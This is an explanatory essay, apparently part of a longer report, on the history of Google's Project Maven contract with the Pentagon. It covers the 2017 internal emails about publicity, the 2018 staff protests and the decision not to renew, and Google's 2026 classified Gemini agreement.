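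In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "all lawful use", according to a source cited in Axios's *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). By then Google had the approvals it had lacked in 2018. It had announced in May 2025 that the Pentagon had authorized products including an air-gapped appliance at Impact Level 6, the level for secret data.

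This agreement is also unpublished, and its terms come from news reports. The Information reported that Google must adjust Gemini's safety filters when the government asks, according to PYMNTS. The BBC reported that the agreement sets limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that it requires appropriate human oversight of the weapons, including target selection. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports both the BBC's account and the Impact Level 6 approval. Google has more company than in 2017. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms and that only Anthropic refused.

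Google has still turned down some military work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon competition for software that would direct drone swarms by spoken command. It officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

Google eventually won the kind of Pentagon business that Black had hoped for, but Maven probably contributed little, since the contracts and the higher approvals came after Google had left the project. The classified agreement has also revived the protests. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned over Google's military contracts in October 2026. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release Google's papers on the classified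 work. None of these reports gives a price for the classified work.

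## How Google's executives argued over publicity, staff objections and renewal

In September 2017, months before most of the company had heard of Maven, a few Google employees discussed by email how to present it. They included Scott Frohman and Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, Fei-Fei Li, and communications staff. Li was the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, on leave from Stanford University, and was famous for ImageNet, a huge database of labelled photographs that researchers used to train image-recognition software. The Intercept did not list Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, among the participants. Reporters have quoted only extracts from the emails, so it isn't always clear who was answering whom.

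### What Li and Black advised

Li wrote, "It's so exciting that we're close to getting MAVEN!" and added that it would be "a great win", according to a passage SiliconANGLE took from Gizmodo's report. Her wording suggests the discussion of publicity began before Google had the contract, while Black's summary describes a finished deal.

Li proposed "good PR" about the Defense Department's use of Google Cloud Platform, the company's rented computing services. She wanted to present the story "from a vanilla cloud technology angle", meaning storage, networks and security, and said her colleagues should "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI".

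She was mainly worried about the press. She wrote that weaponized AI was "probably one of the most sensitized topics of AI", a line Business Insider quoted, and that the story would be "red meat to the media". She reminded her colleagues of Elon Musk's comment about AI causing a third world war, and said Google was already "battling with privacy issues" over AI and data. Google Cloud had spent 2017 promoting "Democratizing AI", and she and Greene had been talking about "Humanistic AI" for businesses. She wrote that she would "be super careful to protect these very positive images".

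Black warned that Google's part in Maven "will eventually get out" and asked, "Wouldn't it be best to have it released on our terms?" She also suggested that the "buzz" around the contract could be good for the company.

In the published extracts, both women wanted Google to announce something. Li cared most about keeping AI out of the announcement, while Black cared most that Google told the story first. An early press release about cloud storage might have satisfied them both, but probably not reporters for long, because the Pentagon had said publicly that Maven existed to apply machine learning to drone video. Any journalist who read that Google was supplying it with storage and networks would have asked about the AI. Li's plan could easily have led to the story she most feared, about a company secretly working on military AI.

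The people on the thread noted that Google had no press plan and agreed that it should set the "narrative" as quickly as possible. Google then announced nothing before Gizmodo broke the story six months later. The reason doesn't appear in any published email. Google's terms with ECS required both companies to consent to a press release, but there is no sign that Google asked for consent and was refused. Black separately wanted to keep Google "under the radar", which would fit a plan to stay quiet until the company was ready, though it may never have reached that point.

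### Was Li hiding weapons work?

Li's email became the most quoted document of the affair. Critics could take it as proof that she knew Google was helping to build weapons and wanted to hide it. She may instead have thought the work was harmless and feared that the press would call it weapons work anyway.

Journalists shortened Li's email in a way that favours the critics. Business Insider began its quotation with "Avoid at ALL COSTS", as if the words opened a sentence and were a complete order. In the longer version, they come halfway through a sentence that begins by recommending publicity. Someone who saw only the short version would naturally conclude that Li wanted to keep the contract secret, when she had proposed announcing it without mentioning AI.

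In a column on 30 May, Fortune (2018) quoted only her worry that the media might pick up "a theme that Google is secretly building AI weapons", or technologies to enable them. On its own, the quotation can sound as if she feared being found out. In the longer version, it comes straight after her remark about privacy and sounds more like one of several public-relations problems she was listing.

Even the longer version seems to be incomplete. Immediately after the warning about mentioning AI, SiliconANGLE's text has the privacy disputes, while Business Insider's has weaponized AI. At least one of them must have left something out without marking the gap.

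The word "theme" supports the kinder interpretation, since it refers to a story the press might tell, whether or not it is true. Li's excitement also supports it, since it would be odd to be excited about a project she believed to be wrong. In an interview later in 2018, she said that before the outcry she had considered the technology "fairly innocuous" and had not expected a staff revolt. She was recalling her views after the outcry, but her account is consistent with the email's tone.

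The second half of Li's sentence about weapons counts against her, because she feared stories not only about AI weapons but also about "AI technologies to enable weapons for the Defense industry". Maven's software did not fire anything, so a story about AI weapons would have been false, but one about enabling weapons would have been much closer to the truth, since the Pentagon wanted Maven to help find targets. Cukor had said something similar at a technology conference that summer. Li may not have known about his remarks, and she was not directly involved in the deal, but as an expert on image recognition she could have seen how the military might use the software.

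The evidence fits a fear of bad press better than an attempt to cover up something she thought was a weapon. That only partly excuses her advice to colleagues to announce the contract without mentioning AI, which was the reason the Pentagon wanted Google. If they had followed it, the public would have had a false picture of the work, even if she believed the work was innocent.

### Li's later explanations

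When The New York Times published parts of the email in May 2018, Li gave the paper a statement, which Business Insider reproduced. She said she believed in "human-centered AI" and that her principles ruled out any work she thought was meant "to weaponize AI". Whether they ruled out Maven depends on what she thought the project was for, which she doesn't say in the quoted part of the statement. She also doesn't explain there why she wanted to leave AI out of the publicity.

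Current and former employees told Business Insider that some colleagues had criticized Li over the emails, which had embarrassed both her and the company.

Li returned to the controversy in her memoir, *The Worlds I See*. According to Publishers Weekly's review (2023), she remembers being in an "awkward" position at Google, believing that her colleagues meant well but fearing that AI might bring about "digital authoritarianism". In the email, she had instead written about Google's image and the press. Both concerns may be sincere, since people don't usually put all their doubts into a message to the sales team. But the email is stronger evidence of what she thought in 2017 than a memoir published six years later. The review also describes the Pentagon contract as one for facial recognition, which does not match any contemporary account of Maven.

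Li's memoir opens with her testimony to a congressional committee on 26 June 2018, less than four weeks after Google said it would leave Maven. In that chapter, *Pins and Needles in D.C.* (published online by Macmillan), she recalls the "techlash", the growing public anger at Silicon Valley, and places herself "well within its epicenter" because of her job at Google Cloud. She does not mention Maven there. She writes that she worried about looking like an industry insider only months before returning to Stanford full time.

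### Greene faces the staff

Most employees outside the cloud division knew nothing about the contract until February 2018, when questions began to spread on internal message boards, according to BNN Bloomberg. By then Google had been working on Maven for five months. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who had joined in 2011 and resigned over Maven in April, said that managers seemed surprised by the reaction when they told staff more about the programme. Li and Black had predicted trouble with the press in their emails, but none of the published lines mentions Google's own staff.

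The engineers who refused to build the air gap became known inside Google as the "Group of Nine". Bloomberg's sources called their refusal a catalyst for the larger protests. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, several Google engineers had threatened to resign over allegations that the company had helped the government. At a meeting, they told Hölzle, "this isn't why we signed up for the company". A former senior executive who attended said that Hölzle had supported them. In 2018 Hölzle again had to respond to engineers, who were now objecting to part of the company's own sales strategy.

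A petition to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spread more widely. Its signatories wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked for a clear policy against ever building warfare technology. By 4 April more than 3,100 people had signed it, including dozens of senior engineers, as Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in The New York Times. By the beginning of June it had more than 4,000 signatures, which BNN Bloomberg put at about 5 per cent of full-time staff. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter demanding that Google end the contract.

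Reports differ on how many people resigned. The Intercept put the number at about a dozen. Gizmodo wrote of "dozens" on 1 June, in a report that TOLOnews republished. The lower figure is probably right, because Business Insider later gave it too.

Greene defended the contract as small, citing the $9 million figure that she later withdrew. At a staff meeting in April, reported by Defense One and summarized in Fortune (2018), she said she was sorry that Google had signed the contract without ethical principles for the use of its technology. She told employees that the company was drafting these principles and would take on no more work like Maven until they were ready.

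In a later public post, *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) wrote that Google "saw the need for a set of principles" when it first considered the contract. If so, Google's leaders knew in 2017 that they lacked rules for this kind of work but signed the contract anyway.

Other leaders disagreed about military work in general. The New York Times reported on 30 May 2018 that Sergey Brin had told staff it was better for peace if the world's militaries worked with international companies like Google rather than only with nationalistic defence contractors. Pichai said he wanted guidelines that would last. DeepMind's leaders were completely opposed to military and surveillance work, and Google had agreed when it bought the laboratory in 2014 not to use DeepMind's technology for either. This may be why Cukor couldn't get a reply from DeepMind when he was looking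 for a partner.

Brin's argument is serious, because if the Pentagon was going to have this software anyway, a supplier with a worldwide staff and a public reputation might have used its influence to restrain how the Pentagon used it. But Google had little influence over what analysts did with the finished software, and it had kept the contract secret from most of the employees whose objections might have helped.

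By June, Greene was also trying to repair her standing with the staff. In her 8 June email withdrawing the $9 million figure, she admitted that she "did not always have accurate information" about Maven and wrote of a "trust issue that has developed" over the previous five months. She said she had not corrected herself sooner because the correction would have leaked. The fear of publicity in the 2017 emails had spread to internal communication, and Google's leaders were now withholding facts from employees partly to prevent leaks to the press.

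### No follow-on contract, but no cancellation

On Friday 1 June 2018, Greene told a weekly Google Cloud staff meeting called "Weather Report" that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ended in March 2019. "We've always said this was an 18-month contract," she said, according to people familiar with the meeting who spoke to Fortune (2018).

The first part of Greene's answer made it sound as if the contract were simply running its course. But three people told Gizmodo she had also said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now. She said Google had taken the work when it was pursuing military business more aggressively.

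These were mostly reasons of business and reputation, and they are more believable than an ethical explanation. Google had always said that its Maven work was non-offensive, so by its own account a ban on weapons work would not have required it to leave. Maven brought in very little money, and the protests had made the larger contracts it was supposed to help win a source of further trouble with the engineers who would have to do the work.

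Google published AI principles on 7 June 2018, pledging to refuse projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance (Kelleher 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). It removed the pledge on weapons in 2025.

As of June 2018, Google had made no commitment to turn down other military AI contracts, The Intercept reported. Employees who had opposed Maven were pleased but cautious. "We demonstrated that employees have a voice," one staff email read, according to the NZ Herald, and several employees said they would oppose further Pentagon contracts too. An anonymous Twitter account called Angry Google warned the protesters not to start "popping champagne bottles yet".

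The warning was reasonable. In 2026 more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military AI work, according to The Next Web. Google made the classified agreement anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the employees' leverage now appeared limited. The 2026 letter had about a seventh as many signatures as the 2018 petition, though more senior managers signed it than were reported to have signed in 2018.

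The protesters had also asked Google in 2018 to cancel the contract, which on 1 June still had about nine months to run, half its full length. Greene refused in her public post, writing that "Google Cloud honors its contracts" and that the company was working with its customer to meet its obligations "in a way that works long-term for them".

Greene had a good commercial reason to refuse to cancel. A hospital or bank deciding whether to move its records to Google's cloud needs to know that the company won't drop a customer mid-contract because Google employees object. Cancelling would have been especially damaging while Google was trying to persuade government agencies that it was as dependable as Amazon and Microsoft.

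However, waiting for the contract to expire conceded very little to employees who thought the work itself was wrong. User testing was due to begin in the same month that Greene announced the exit, so Google was still under contract when the military planned to start using what Google's engineers had built.
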